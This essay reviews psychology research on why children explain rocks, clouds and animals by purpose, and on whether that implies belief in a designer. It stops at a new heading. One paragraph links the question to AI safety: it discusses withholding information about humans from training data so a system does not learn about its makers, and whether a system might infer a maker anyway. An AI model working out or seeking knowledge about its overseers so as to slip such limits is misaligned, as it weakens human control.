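# Human overattribution of purpose, and whether a learner would infer a designer by default

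## Purpose, design and the question of a default

People often explain natural things by their purpose, and young children do so more freely than adults. A child might say that clouds are for raining or that mountains are for climbing. Some psychologists conclude from this that people infer design by default, assuming that someone made the world on purpose until schooling or reflection corrects them. Others think that children distinguish things that have a purpose from things that don't in much the same way as adults, or that explaining things by their purpose has little to do with believing in a maker.

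In the best-known example, from *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen (1999) asked American schoolchildren whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up over a long time or so that animals would not sit on it and smash it. Many of the children preferred the answer about the animals. Choosing between two supplied answers is weaker evidence than volunteering one, but few adults made the same choice.

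### Chairs, hearts and rocks

The answer about the animals is a teleological explanation, which explains a thing or event by what it is for. Such explanations usually contain "so that" or "in order to". They can be puzzling because people sit on a chair only after somebody has built it, so the sitting seems to come too late to explain the chair. The puzzle is easy to solve for chairs, because the carpenter already had sitting in mind, and that earlier intention caused the chair to be built. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, credit this solution to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

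Hearts are a harder case, since on the scientific account nobody designed them. Yet almost everyone accepts that people have hearts in order to pump blood. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that X has the function Z when Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Either a carpenter's plan or natural selection can satisfy both conditions. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, gives the example of green and brown beetles living on brown ground. Birds find and eat the green ones, the brown ones survive to breed, and after some generations every beetle is brown. The later beetles are brown because that colour hid the earlier ones, so "They are brown in order to hide" is true, even though no one intended it. The same sentence is false if the speaker means that God or Nature recoloured the beetles, or that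 they turned brown because they needed to.

A rock's points fail Wright's test. They may well keep animals off, but erosion or some other physical process produced them, and any earlier effect on animals played no part. Kelemen makes the same point about rivers, which water fields and house fish but did not form to do either. The test also excludes accidental uses. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives the example of noses, which hold up spectacles but don't exist for that reason.

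In five experiments by Lombrozo and Carey, participants largely followed something like Wright's rule. They accepted a purpose as an explanation only when the purpose had helped to bring the thing about. Some also required the process to follow a general, predictable pattern rather than a one-off chain of accidents. If children reason the same way, a child who accepts the explanation of the rock has the same idea of explanation as an adult but a different belief about how rocks come to be. One obvious possibility is that the child believes someone made them. However, a rule that describes adults may not describe a seven-year-old.

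The philosopher Robert Cummins defined function more loosely, as what a part contributes to some larger system, regardless of why the part exists. The heart's pumping, for example, helps deliver oxygen however the heart came to exist. Kampourakis notes that by this definition even an arrangement of rocks could have the function of widening a river delta. Someone who says in this sense that rain is for the plants may mean only that the plants depend on it, which is true.

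### Three claims in one answer

"It is pointy so that animals won't sit on it" can therefore mean three things. The speaker may mean only that the pointiness is for something, or also that someone made it pointy for that purpose. The speaker may even claim to know who made it and what they wanted. Writers on the subject often slip from one of these claims to another, and much of the disagreement about children comes from this.

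Something can have a purpose without having a designer, as the heart does. This distinction is ancient. Plato, in the *Timaeus*, described the universe as the work of a divine craftsman, whereas Aristotle located the purposes of living things in the organisms themselves. In his view, an animal has an organ because the organ is useful to its life, and no one designed it. Kampourakis similarly separates two inferences that others treat as one. He argues that students can soundly infer a wing's purpose from its structure, but go wrong when they then infer a designer from that purpose.

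Something can have a maker without having a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in defining artifacts, gives the example of a woodcarver, who produces shavings without intending to. A stick that someone throws for a dog has a use but no maker. And someone who finds an odd piece of metal in a ploughed field can be certain that a person made it without knowing who that was or what they wanted it for. Knowledge of what the maker wanted usually comes from outside the object.

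Kelemen and DiYanni (2005), in *Intuitions About Origins*, took the unusual step of asking about purpose and about a maker separately. They asked 55 London schoolchildren, aged six to seven or nine to ten, why the first ever mountain, river, bird, monkey, thunderstorm, flood, boat and hat existed. Later they asked whether someone or something had made each one or whether it "just happened", and, if a child thought it had a maker, who or what that was. Children who gave purposes to natural things were also more likely to say that someone had made them, but the link was modest. The correlations were about 0.3, which means that one set of answers accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other.

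Their data also give a reason not to infer much from a child's silence about makers. When asked, most of the children agreed both that a hat has a purpose and that someone made it. But of those who accepted a purpose for the hat, only 18% had mentioned both the purpose and a maker when they first explained it in their own words. People leave out what they take to be obvious. So if a child says only that "rivers are for fish to live in", that is poor evidence of whether the child believes someone made rivers.

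The children usually named different kinds of makers for artifacts and nature. When they named an agent, it was a human 82% of the time for artifacts such as boats and hats, and God, Jesus or Allah 83% of the time for natural features such as mountains and rivers. They must have learned those religious names from other people.

### The design stance and the teleological stance

Two technical terms cover parts of this ground, and authors do not agree on how to use either.

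The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the design stance as a method of prediction. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves from its program by assuming that every part works properly, without considering what the parts are made of. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which one predicts from the laws of nature, and the intentional stance, in which one treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His examples of the design stance include a typewriter whose bell rings near the margin and a plant that grows denser foliage after heavy pruning, which one can predict whether or not anyone made the plant.

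But Dennett did not keep to this sense. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) point out that he often wrote as though design implied a designer, as when he described reverse engineering as recovering the original engineers' reasons, or spoke of Mother Nature designing organisms. They recommend splitting the term. Someone who takes their "teleological design stance" assumes only that the thing has parts with functions, while someone who takes their "intentional designer stance" also assumes that a rational agent gave the parts those functions.

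In research on children, taking the design stance usually has the stronger meaning of treating a thing as something that someone made for a purpose, and Kelemen and DiYanni use the term this way. A child who takes the design stance towards cups thinks that a cup is for drinking because its maker made it for drinking, even if the family keeps pencils in it. This is the meaning that matters for whether people infer a designer. Kampourakis stretches it a little, since he thinks that students can treat an animal's parts *as if* someone had designed them without believing that anyone did.

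Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, gave the name "teleological stance" to the way one-year-olds make sense of actions. Infants interpret a movement as an efficient way to reach a goal, given the obstacles in the way. They can do this without attributing any thoughts to the mover. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the difference with the old joke about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its goal, without referring to a state of mind as "It wanted to be on the other side" does.

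Other authors, including the psychologist Frank Keil, use "teleological stance" for the habit of seeing purposes in objects. Keil thinks that children restrict purpose to artifacts and the parts of living things. This habit could be related to the ability to see goals in movements. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely observe that people look for purposes in tools, institutions and even lifeless nature as well as in movements, but they add that nobody knows whether the same mental mechanism is responsible. Until this is known, an infant's skill at recognizing the goal of a moving shape is little evidence of where that infant will later think rocks come from.

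### Hits and false alarms

It is easier to judge how well people detect design if we count hits, where they call a designed thing designed, separately from false alarms, where they call an undesigned thing designed. In Kelemen and DiYanni's study, children said that someone had made the artifacts 87% of the time, and said the same of mountains and rivers 42% of the time. If nobody made mountains and rivers, the first figure is the hit rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. A believer in creation would count both as hits, so the scoring depends on what one believes was designed.

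Neither rate is very informative alone. A child who answered "someone made it" to everything would have a perfect hit rate without being able to tell artifacts from natural objects. The reliability of a "someone made it" answer also depends on how common designed things are. At the children's two rates, about two in three of these answers would be right in a collection that is half artifacts and half natural objects. If there were nine natural objects for every artifact, fewer than one in five would be right.

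### Default or discovery

A default here means a belief that arises early, without teaching and on weak evidence, whereas a discovery requires evidence, comparison and reasoning. Both can lead to the conclusion that someone made an object. An archaeology student who learns to tell a hand axe from a stone split by frost is making discoveries. She has handled many of both, a teacher has usually shown her what to look for, and she does worse when she has to hurry. The child with the pointy rock, by contrast, has never compared rocks shaped by people with natural ones.

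Researchers have tried to distinguish a default belief from a learned one by the age at which it appears, whether anyone had to teach it, how much evidence it takes, and whether it returns when people have no time to think. To study the role of teaching, Kelemen and Casler interviewed Mexican-descent mothers over two weeks about their preschool children's questions. Many of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and the parents mostly answered with causes. The children's preference for purposes therefore does not come directly from their parents' explanations, although children also listen to other people.

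In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge explanations as good or bad, some at speed and others without hurry. The hurried students accepted more scientifically unwarranted purposes, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life, but made no more mistakes on the control statements. Education seems to have suppressed the tendency without removing it. However, long practice can make a habit as quick as an inborn tendency (adults read words automatically, though they all had to learn), so a belief that returns under time pressure may itself have been learned. Its return is stronger evidence of a default when other signs agree.

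The sentence about the sun states a purpose but doesn't mention a maker. A student who accepts it in a hurry shows, at most, that people assume a purpose by default. Inferring that someone made the thing for that purpose might also be a default, or it might be a further step that only some people take.

The distinction matters for AI safety, where some researchers have proposed training systems on narrow subjects and leaving out information about people, so that the systems do not learn about their makers. If a system has to discover the idea of a maker from evidence, withholding that evidence can at least delay the discovery, and the delay should be longer the less the system sees of human work. If the idea is a default, withholding evidence may not prevent it, because an orderly world or a series of tasks that seem to have a purpose might be enough to prompt it. Withholding could still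 keep the system from learning who its makers are and what they want. Human children are an uncertain guide to which case applies. Kelemen suggests that they may get the idea from a first year spent among objects that are there for people to use, such as spoons and diapers, and an AI system need not start that way.

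## The view that people see purpose by default

Kelemen's thesis, which she calls promiscuous teleology, is that young children treat things of every kind, living or not, as existing for a purpose. Her explanation begins with the premise that by the time children start to wonder about nature, they know a good deal about people but very little about geology or the weather.

### Natural things as quasi-artifacts

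Soon after infants begin to recognize the goals of actions, they notice that people use objects to reach those goals. Some experiments suggest that children take the design stance towards unfamiliar tools by age four or five, while others put this at six or seven. Kelemen points out that American schools teach little about how mountains or clouds form until late in elementary school. A child who wonders why there are rivers therefore has no physical explanation available and falls back on the kind that works for cups and spoons, treating the river as what Kelemen calls a "quasi-artifact".

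The "quasi" distinguishes Kelemen's account from that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who claimed in 1929 that young children cannot reason about physical causes and so believe that people made everything. Later researchers found that infants do reason about physical causes, and that preschoolers know people make chairs but not clouds. In Kelemen's account, children leave a river's maker unspecified or assume that it isn't human.

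A quasi-artifact also does not have to serve people. A bicycle is for riding, but its pedals are for moving the bicycle. Similarly, a child could think that a rock is pointy for its own protection and still see the rock as something like an artifact. Kelemen therefore makes no prediction about which kinds of purpose children will prefer. As a result, some awkward findings do not count against her thesis, but they cannot support it either.

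Kelemen asks why a child who lacks an explanation should assume a purpose, when a simple physical cause or "I don't know" would do as well. She answers that humans evolved as social animals, so explaining behaviour by goals comes easily to them and they extend the habit to objects. She adds that before the rise of modern science, Western adults commonly saw the land, the waters and the climate as parts of a plan to provide living things with a home. But most of those adults had learned from childhood that God created the world, so their example can't show whether the tendency is natural or comes from a religious upbringing.

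Keil's rival thesis, selective teleology, predicts that children will see purposes in chairs and hearts but not in rocks. Kelemen predicts that they will also see purposes in rocks until they learn how rocks form.

### What mountains are for

Kelemen's earliest tests appear in *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children* (Kelemen, 1999). Four- and five-year-olds helped a puppet become wiser by telling him when he asked a silly question, or one that has no answer. After the children had practiced with unrelated silly questions, the puppet showed them pictures of artifacts, living things and non-living natural things, and asked what each one, or some part of it, was for.

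Adults who answered the same questions gave functions to clocks and feet, but generally thought it silly to ask what a tiger or a mountain is for. The children knew they could call a question silly, yet they found a function for almost everything. They said that mountains were for climbing, clouds for raining, and tigers for walking around and going in the zoo.

Such answers are weak evidence on their own, because a child who says that mountains are for climbing, or clouds for raining, may only mean that people climb mountains and clouds rain. So Kelemen ran a follow-up in which two characters disagreed. One said that a tiger is "made for something", such as walking and being seen at a zoo. The other said that tigers aren't made for anything and that these are just things they can do. The preschoolers tended to agree that things of all kinds, including lions and icebergs, are made for something,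 while the adults agreed only about artifacts and the parts of living things.

So the children were doing more than listing uses, but it is less clear that they had a maker in mind. English speakers say that two people were made for each other without believing that anyone made them that way, and a four-year-old may hear "made for" as a stronger way of saying "for". A young child may also prefer the character who gives an answer about tigers to the one who says there isn't one.

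### Pointy rocks

Kelemen designed the study of pointy rocks partly to avoid the word "for". She tested 16 undergraduates and 48 children from an inner-city American school, with 16 children each from the first, second and fourth grades (average ages about seven, eight and ten). The first and second graders had not yet been formally taught physical science.

Each participant saw pictures of four prehistoric animals, each paired with a non-living thing from its surroundings (a pointy rock, a still pond, some grainy sand or a green stone). Kelemen asked why the animal had a certain body part, why it behaved in a certain way, and why the non-living thing had a certain property. After each question she offered a physical answer and a teleological one, and the participant chose whichever "made most sense".

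The teleological answers came in two versions, which Kelemen calls self-serving and social. In the self-serving version, the feature benefits the thing that has it, as when the rock's points keep animals off. In the social version, the feature benefits others, as when the points let itchy animals scratch themselves. Body parts usually benefit the animal that has them, whereas artifacts benefit their users, so comparing the two versions might show whether children think of a rock more as an animal or more as a tool. Each participant heard self-serving purposes with two of the picture pairs and social purposes with the other two.

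The table shows how often participants chose the teleological answer for the four non-living things. The last column comes from a second study with different participants, who first had a short lesson about clouds.

| Group | Self-serving purposes | Social purposes | Both versions | Both versions, after the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graders | 78% | 63% | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 72% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
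| Fourth graders | 44% | 69% | 57% | 44% |
| Adults | 13% | 9% | 11% | 11% |

Someone choosing at random would pick the purpose half the time, so these figures have to be compared with 50%. By that standard, the younger children clearly but not overwhelmingly preferred purposes, and the adults very strongly preferred physical causes. The answers of individual participants show much the same pattern. If 16 children had chosen at random, about five would have picked the purpose for at least three of the four things. In fact, 11 first graders, 12 second graders and seven fourth graders did so. Eleven of the 16 adults never chose a purpose.

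The kind of purpose children preferred changed with age. First graders leaned towards purposes that benefited the rock itself, second graders accepted either kind, and fourth graders reliably preferred only those that benefited other things. Kelemen suggests that the fourth graders may have absorbed popular ideas about ecology, in which the parts of nature support one another. The relational account, which *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013) offers as an alternative to Kelemen's, fits the fourth graders' preference at least as well.

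A forced choice also depends on the quality of both answers, and some of the physical ones were poor. One was that the stones were green because coloured stuff had mixed together, which explains little. Adults choose such an answer because they recognize it as the right sort of explanation, even if it is vague. A seven-year-old who doesn't recognize it may choose the purpose just because it makes a better story. Kelemen told participants they could suggest their own answers, which helps a little, but picking one of two answers is much easier than inventing a third.

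### A lesson about clouds

Kelemen also worried that the children might have taken the task for a game of make-believe. She therefore began her second study, with new groups of the same size, by explaining how scientists think clouds form. The sun heats water and turns some of it into vapour, which she described as bubbles too small to see. The vapour rises and cools into drops, which collect into a cloud. She then asked the participants to think like scientists when answering the questions about animals, rocks, sand and ponds.

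The lesson made almost no difference to the younger children. Each grade gave 64 answers about non-living things, and the number that cited a purpose was two lower than in the first study for both first and second graders. For fourth graders it was eight lower, which brought them down to chance, but even this change was too small to be statistically reliable.

This makes it unlikely that the children were only playing. But it doesn't show that teaching has no effect, since a lesson about clouds doesn't explain why rocks are pointy. A child would have had to draw a general rule from one example within minutes and apply it to something quite different.

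In the first study, first graders chose purposes for the animals' body parts only 53% of the time, close to chance. They seemed readier to give a purpose to a rock than to a long neck, which neither Kelemen's theory nor Keil's predicts. In the second study, a new group of first graders answered the same questions about body parts and chose self-serving purposes 75% of the time and social ones 84% of the time. Kelemen treats the earlier result as an anomaly, and she is probably right. But if a figure for 16 children can move by 20 or 30 points from one group to the next, smaller differences between grades don't mean much.

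In a later study, *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, Kelemen (2003) tried a more explicit lesson on second graders in Boston. Twelve of the 23 children heard the original explanation of clouds. For the other 11, she added a sample question about why clouds have fluffy parts, with a purpose and a physical cause to choose from, and told them which answer a scientist would give. This nearly told them how to answer the test questions. Yet they chose purposes more often than the first group, at 77% against 63% over all the questions, including those about animals. With groups this small, the difference is only borderline, so it doesn't show that the lesson backfired. But the lesson didn't work, even though all the children had studied cloud formation at school the year before.

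The Boston study also removed a possible hint from Kelemen's original version, which had introduced the rocks as lying all around the place where the animal lived. This might have suggested that the rocks were there for the animal's sake. Without that introduction, the children still chose purposes for non-living things more than 70% of the time.

### British and American children

The main study in the 2003 paper took place in West London. Belief in a divine designer is common in the United States, so American children might have picked up their preference for purpose-based explanations from their culture. Britain is similar in many ways but much less religious. In surveys from around 2000, 48% of Americans but only 20% of British people said they attended a religious service at least once a month.

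Kelemen gave 48 British children, aged about seven, eight and ten, the cloud lesson and the same questions that the American children answered. For non-living things, the British children chose explanations based on purpose 59% of the time and the Americans 61%. However, when Kelemen analysed the results by age and kind of purpose, the younger British children's preference for these explanations was only borderline statistically significant.

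The two countries differed more over animals. British and American children were equally willing to say that a body part helps the animal that has it. But younger American children were more likely to accept social purposes, for example that an animal had a big body so that smaller ones could shelter under it from the rain. American seven-year-olds accepted such explanations 75% of the time and eight-year-olds 61%, compared with 47% and 33% for British children. By age ten, children in both countries mostly rejected them. Kelemen thinks the younger Americans may have been influenced by a culture that emphasizes benevolent design more. If so, culture affects which purposes children find believable, but their readiness to see purpose at all has a different source.

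She doesn't claim to have ruled culture out. British children hear less about God than American children do, but she concedes that even a little exposure might be enough to establish the tendency. She would explain this by saying that thinking about intentions comes naturally. In *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?* (2017), Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues reported that children in China, a more secular country, also endorse function-based explanations.

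Parents are another possible source. *Why Things Happen* (Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues, 2005) reports the interviews with Mexican-descent mothers, in which most answers to children's ambiguous questions gave causes. The study covered 48 families in California with children aged three to five. The children asked more about living things and social behaviour than about non-living nature, so parents had relatively few chances to explain rocks and clouds. However, Kelemen notes that when children asked about non-living nature, some parents gave purposes almost as often as causes. A child who asked why it gets dark might be told that it is because we have to go to sleep. Some parents therefore encouraged promiscuous teleology in the area where children differ most from adults.

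### A cloud that can no longer rain

A child might prefer to explain rocks by their purpose when asked an odd question about them, yet never otherwise think of rocks as being for anything. The preference would be a habit of explanation, not part of how the child sees the world. DiYanni and Kelemen (2005), in *Time to get a new mountain?*, tried to separate the two possibilities by asking about things that no longer work. People repair or replace a vacuum cleaner that can no longer suck up dirt. A child who really believes that a cloud is for making rain might say that a cloud that can no longer rain should be repaired or replaced too.

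The participants were 15 children aged five or six, 17 aged seven to nine, and 16 college graduates. For each item, they heard that something had happened to stop it doing what it usually does, and said whether it would need to be fixed or replaced. The non-living items were a mountain that nobody could climb any more, a wind that could no longer blow, and the cloud. Two thirds of the younger children said yes for at least two of the three, and nearly half for all three. The older children were divided. Among the adults, 81% never said yes to a non-living item, although nearly all of them would have replaced a broken artifact.

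DiYanni and Kelemen left out five children who said yes to everything. The rest mostly said no when asked about a television that had come unplugged, a moon that had gone behind a cloud and a bird that was too sleepy to fly. DiYanni and Kelemen take this as evidence that the children weren't using "fix" loosely, for anything that fails to do what it normally does.

This argument is not quite convincing, because the television, the moon and the bird would soon be back to normal, while the cloud's trouble sounded permanent. A child could well think that something has gone badly wrong with a cloud that will never rain again, and that it needs replacing because people need rain, without thinking that clouds exist in order to rain. The result extends the evidence beyond choices between explanations, but it shows more clearly that children expect clouds to rain than that they think somebody intended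 them to.

### Do purposes go with a maker?

If children treat rivers as quasi-artifacts, those who give rivers a purpose should also tend to think that someone made them. Kelemen and DiYanni asked children in London about both and found the correlation of about 0.3 mentioned earlier. The children explained each thing in their own words, then chose between a purpose and a physical cause, and then said whether it had a maker.

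The children's own explanations partly answer the objection to forced choice. The children volunteered an average of 1.1 purposes each for the mountain and the river combined, and about half as many physical causes. Those who volunteered more purposes for natural things also tended to choose more of them later, with a correlation of 0.42. The idea had not come from the experimenter's options, although a "why" question leaves room for a purpose in a way that a "how" question would not.

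The children were also more selective than the word "promiscuous" suggests. They mostly explained thunderstorms and floods by physical causes. The purposes offered for the river and the mountain both described providing a habitat, but 71% chose the purpose for the river and only 38% for the mountain. Kelemen and DiYanni suspect that the children had heard about volcanoes. This fits the idea that purposes fill gaps in knowledge, since knowing a little geology seems to have made the children less likely to choose a purpose.

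The averages for each kind of thing are harder to reconcile with a close tie between purpose and maker.

| Kind of thing | Chose the purpose over the physical cause | Said that someone made it |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm and flood | 30% | 41% |
| Mountain and river | 55% | 42% |
| Bird and monkey | 45% | 66% |
| Boat and hat | 86% | 87% |

Artifacts come first in both columns, but the columns don't otherwise rise and fall together, as they should if children inferred a maker mainly from a purpose. The children were much readier to say that someone had made the animals than the mountain and river, yet they chose purposes for the animals somewhat less often. The supplied answers may partly explain why, since the purposes all benefited something other than the animal, and the physical causes alluded to evolution, which many of the children had probably heard of. When they answered in their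 own words, the children gave purposes to animals about as often as to mountains and rivers. Even so, something besides purpose must have led them to think that the first bird and monkey had a maker.

In one of the tests, children who mentioned a maker in their own explanations of natural things were no more likely than others to give purposes. Kelemen and DiYanni reply that the children may have left the maker unmentioned, as they did with hats. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

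The order of the questions is another problem. A child who has just said that rivers exist to give fish a home, and is then asked whether someone made rivers, might say yes to be consistent. Kelemen and DiYanni doubt this, partly because the children didn't know the question was coming, but a child could still remember an earlier answer when asked. Their better argument is that the older children gave many purposes in their own words and then moved towards physical causes when they heard some, so they weren't trying very hard to be consistent.

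Religion could also produce the correlation. School records listed 40% of the children as Christian, 31% as Muslim and 11% as having no religion. To respect parents' privacy, the researchers did not ask them about their religious practice or teaching. A child who has learned at home that God made rivers to water the earth has learned both that rivers have a purpose and that someone made them. The study had 55 children and no measure of what each had learned, so it can show that the two beliefs are weakly linked, but not that one causes the other.

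### Children as "intuitive theists"

Kelemen also relies on the work of the psychologist Margaret Evans, who asked children in the American Midwest how the first animal of a kind, such as a sun bear, got here on earth. Kelemen and DiYanni report that eight- to ten-year-olds favoured creation by God whether or not they came from Christian fundamentalist homes. They gave such answers about 70% of the time when they used their own words, and more than 90% of the time when they chose from answers Evans supplied.

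The answers of her younger children are more of a problem for the idea of a default. When five- to seven-year-olds from non-fundamentalist homes answered in their own words, they said that the animal had simply appeared, or had come out of the ground, as often as they said that God had made it. They strongly preferred God only when that answer was offered as a choice. Belief in a creator seems to have become more common in children's own explanations between about six and nine, as though they were learning it. If the belief came first and learning later corrected it, the youngest children should express it most freely. However, younger children are worse at putting such ideas into words, which may partly explain the difference.

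In *Are Children “Intuitive Theists”?* (2004), Kelemen brings these lines of research together. She asks whether children are disposed to see nature as the product of a nonhuman designer, rather than believing, as Piaget thought, that people made everything. To show that children have the necessary concepts, she reviews research on how they think about agents, artifacts and imaginary companions, which are agents nobody can see. She concludes cautiously that, by about age five, describing children as intuitive theists "may have explanatory value and practical relevance".

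Even this modest claim goes beyond the direct evidence. Children may have the concepts needed to imagine an unseen designer without using them to explain rivers. Kelemen and DiYanni tested nobody younger than six, and wrote that they could not firmly conclude whether the two ideas are connected any earlier. The only evidence they could cite for preschoolers was that some had agreed that lions and icebergs are "made for something", which they called suggestive.

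## The view that purpose talk is not belief in a designer

Kelemen's evidence consists mostly of purposes that children accepted or offered, and other psychologists have disputed what it means. Keil thinks children see no purpose in rocks when the question is fair. Supporters of the relational account agree that children find purposes in nature, but think the children are describing what is useful to whom. More recently, Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo have proposed that people accept a purpose when a thing's form seems to suit that purpose, often without considering how the thing came about.

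### Purposes only for tools and living things

Selective teleology grew out of a dispute about how children understand living things. The psychologist Susan Carey had argued that until elementary school, children understand them only through what they know about people's minds. Keil replied that even very young children have a separate understanding of living things, with an inborn sensitivity to function at its core. In his view, they know that feet and hands do something for the animal that has them, but they don't think this way about a rock because its structure is too simple to prompt the thought.

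If both hearts and hammers have functions, children need some way to tell the two kinds of function apart. Keil suggested that they notice who benefits. In one of his studies, three-year-olds judged that a barb on a rose benefits the rose, but that a barb on barbed wire benefits someone else. In another, preschoolers thought an animal was more likely to pass on an odd trait, such as a white stomach, if the trait kept it healthy than if it kept it happy. Critics objected that many items in the second study did not clearly separate biological benefits from social ones.

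Keil tested the selective view directly in 1992. He showed kindergartners and second graders either a plant or an emerald and asked why it was green. The children could answer that being green "helps there be more of them" or that tiny parts mix together to give the colour. Second graders preferred the purpose for plants and the physical cause for emeralds. Kindergartners leaned the same way, but not reliably. Kelemen later found nearly the opposite when she asked second graders about pointy rocks.

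Kelemen blames Keil's wording. People usually say "helps there be more" or "better for" about living things, because only living things respond to help. A child might therefore have rejected the purpose for the emerald because it sounded like a remark about breeding. Kelemen instead used "so that", which suits a rock as well as an animal. Her objection is a good one, but she also changed most of the objects and the supplied answers, so her results don't prove that the wording made the difference. If the wording did matter, then children consider whether a purpose makes sense for a stone before accepting it.

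Letting children ask the questions avoids the problem of supplied answers. *What Do Children Want To Know About Animals And Artifacts?* (Greif, Kemler Nelson, Keil and colleagues, 2006) introduced 32 preschoolers to unfamiliar animals, such as a tarsier and a pangolin, and to unfamiliar artifacts, such as a "garflom" for flattening towels. The children asked "What is it?" about both. Beyond that, they tended to ask what the artifacts were for, and what the animals ate, where they lived and what kind of animal they were. They never asked a question that an adult would consider inappropriate, such as what a pangolin is for.

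When children ask "What is it?" about an artifact, even that may be a question about function. In *When Children Ask, "What Is It?" What Do They Want To Know About Artifacts?* (Kemler Nelson, Egan and Holt, 2004), children who heard only the object's name in reply tended to ask more questions, while those who heard its function seemed satisfied.

Children of about the same age had told Kelemen's puppet that tigers are for going in the zoo. So preschoolers can give a purpose for an animal when asked, but don't seem to wonder about it themselves. This is awkward for the view that they treat everything as a quasi-artifact, because a child who thought of a pangolin that way should be curious about its use. In *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) suggest in reply that children fall back on a purpose when they have to explain why something exists and don't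 know the cause, but that their curiosity about a new animal covers much more than why it exists. This reply keeps the default but narrows it to an answer children turn to when they are stuck, rather than the way they ordinarily see the world.

However, Greif and colleagues gave the children no rocks or clouds to ask about, the cases on which Keil and Kelemen disagree most. Selective teleology also doesn't explain why children in several countries chose purposes for rocks when the wording was neutral. Keil could attribute those choices to the forced-choice format, but the London schoolchildren also volunteered purposes for rivers and mountains.

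### Useful to whom?

The psychologists bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin accept that such answers are sincere but interpret them differently. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, they propose that "clouds are for raining" can describe a relation between clouds and the creatures that need rain, from those creatures' point of view. They call their account "relational-deictic" because the meaning of deictic words, such as "here" and "you", also depends on point of view.

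They begin with two puzzles for Kelemen. Infants can already tell animals from artifacts, so why would schoolchildren confuse them? And if people need Western science education to stop seeing nature as designed, why do many Indigenous people without that education know more about the plants and animals around them than most educated Westerners do?

The first puzzle does little harm to Kelemen's account, in which children treat clouds as quasi-artifacts without confusing them with cups.

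The second puzzle depends on what the experts know. De Smedt and De Cruz describe Quechua farmers in Peru and Bolivia who decide when to plant potatoes by how bright the Pleiades, a star cluster, look in June. In El Niño years, high thin clouds dim the stars and the rains come late and sparse, so when the stars look dim, the farmers wait several weeks to plant. This method works equally well whether or not the farmers think somebody made the rain. So people can know a great deal about how things in nature depend on one another and still be wrong about how those things began.

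The relational account is more persuasive as a description of what people mean. Suppose someone asks whether pine trees grow in the mountains of California because they are homes for birds. One might say no, because trees grow from seeds, or yes, because birds such as jays nest in the pines, eat insects that harm them and spread their seeds. The second answer is about the tree's relation to the bird and doesn't require anyone to have planned the tree. It is also good ecology, since according to De Smedt and De Cruz, traffic noise has driven western scrub jays out of some pine forests, and the pines there are doing badly without the jays, which bury seeds and forget where many of them are.

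The pine tree differs from the rock because jays help to produce the next generation of pines. Housing birds is therefore part of the reason the pines are there, which comes close to meeting Wright's conditions for a real function. A rock gets nothing from the animal that scratches itself on it. For ojalehto and colleagues, the rock is "for" scratching from the animal's point of view at that moment, which is true as a description of how the animal uses it. But Kelemen asked why the rock was pointy, and the animal's use of it doesn't explain that. A child who gives this answer has either made a mistake about the cause or answered a different question. Young children may well be answering a different question, but the pine tree example doesn't show that they are.

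The relational account makes three predictions. People should see one thing as having several purposes, which change with the context. Those purposes should reflect the points of view of the creatures involved. And they should arise from relations within nature, whether or not people also believe in a designer outside it. The first prediction doesn't distinguish between the two theories very well, because a designer can also give one thing several purposes, as with a pocket knife.

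The third prediction is more useful, and some evidence supports it. Alzheimer's patients accept more purposes for natural things than healthy people of their age, but are no more likely to mention a creator. The weak link between purposes and makers among the London children also fits this prediction. The relational account can't by itself explain why these children so often said that someone had made the mountain and the river, because seeing that fish need rivers gives a child no reason to think that someone made them.

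ojalehto and colleagues also reinterpret a study of preschoolers that Kelemen and four colleagues published in 2003. The children expected an otter to share a habit, such as living in water, with a booby (a seabird that also has webbed feet) more than with a weasel, which looks more like an otter overall. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that children see animals as quasi-artifacts. But Korean adults also rely less than Western adults on an animal's category when they reason about its properties, and researchers had attributed this to culture. ojalehto and colleagues think it simpler to say that both the children and the Korean adults pay attention to relations.

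They also reexamined what the children said. When an experimenter asked why birds go up in trees, children said that the birds could eat insects or build a nest there, or that "they love living there". Answers about relations and points of view were exactly as common as those that Kelemen's team counted as functions.

None of these answers suggests a designer. A bird that flies up to a branch to eat insects has a goal of its own, and an adult would explain its behaviour the same way. The reinterpretation therefore removes one piece of support for the idea of quasi-artifacts, but it can't apply to rocks, which have no goals.

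A better test would change the physical answers children can choose from. In the usual tasks, one such answer is that the earth has trees because they grow from tree seeds, which explains very little. In 2013, ojalehto and colleagues were preparing to offer a cause that is also a relation, namely that animals, birds and insects pollinate trees and spread their seeds. If children like purposes because purposes describe relations, many should choose this cause over a purpose. If they want to know what trees are for, they should choose it no more often than other causes.

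Schachner and colleagues tested the relational account in another way, by studying people in China, where adults tend to group things by their relations more than Americans do. If relational thinking produces talk of purposes, Chinese adults should readily accept purposes for natural things, but they rejected them much as Western adults do. Schachner and colleagues count this against the account. But they didn't measure how their participants grouped things, and the adults were university students in Beijing. ojalehto and colleagues, who think Western-style schooling teaches people to stop giving relational answers, could reply that it had taught these students to do so.

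### When form fits function

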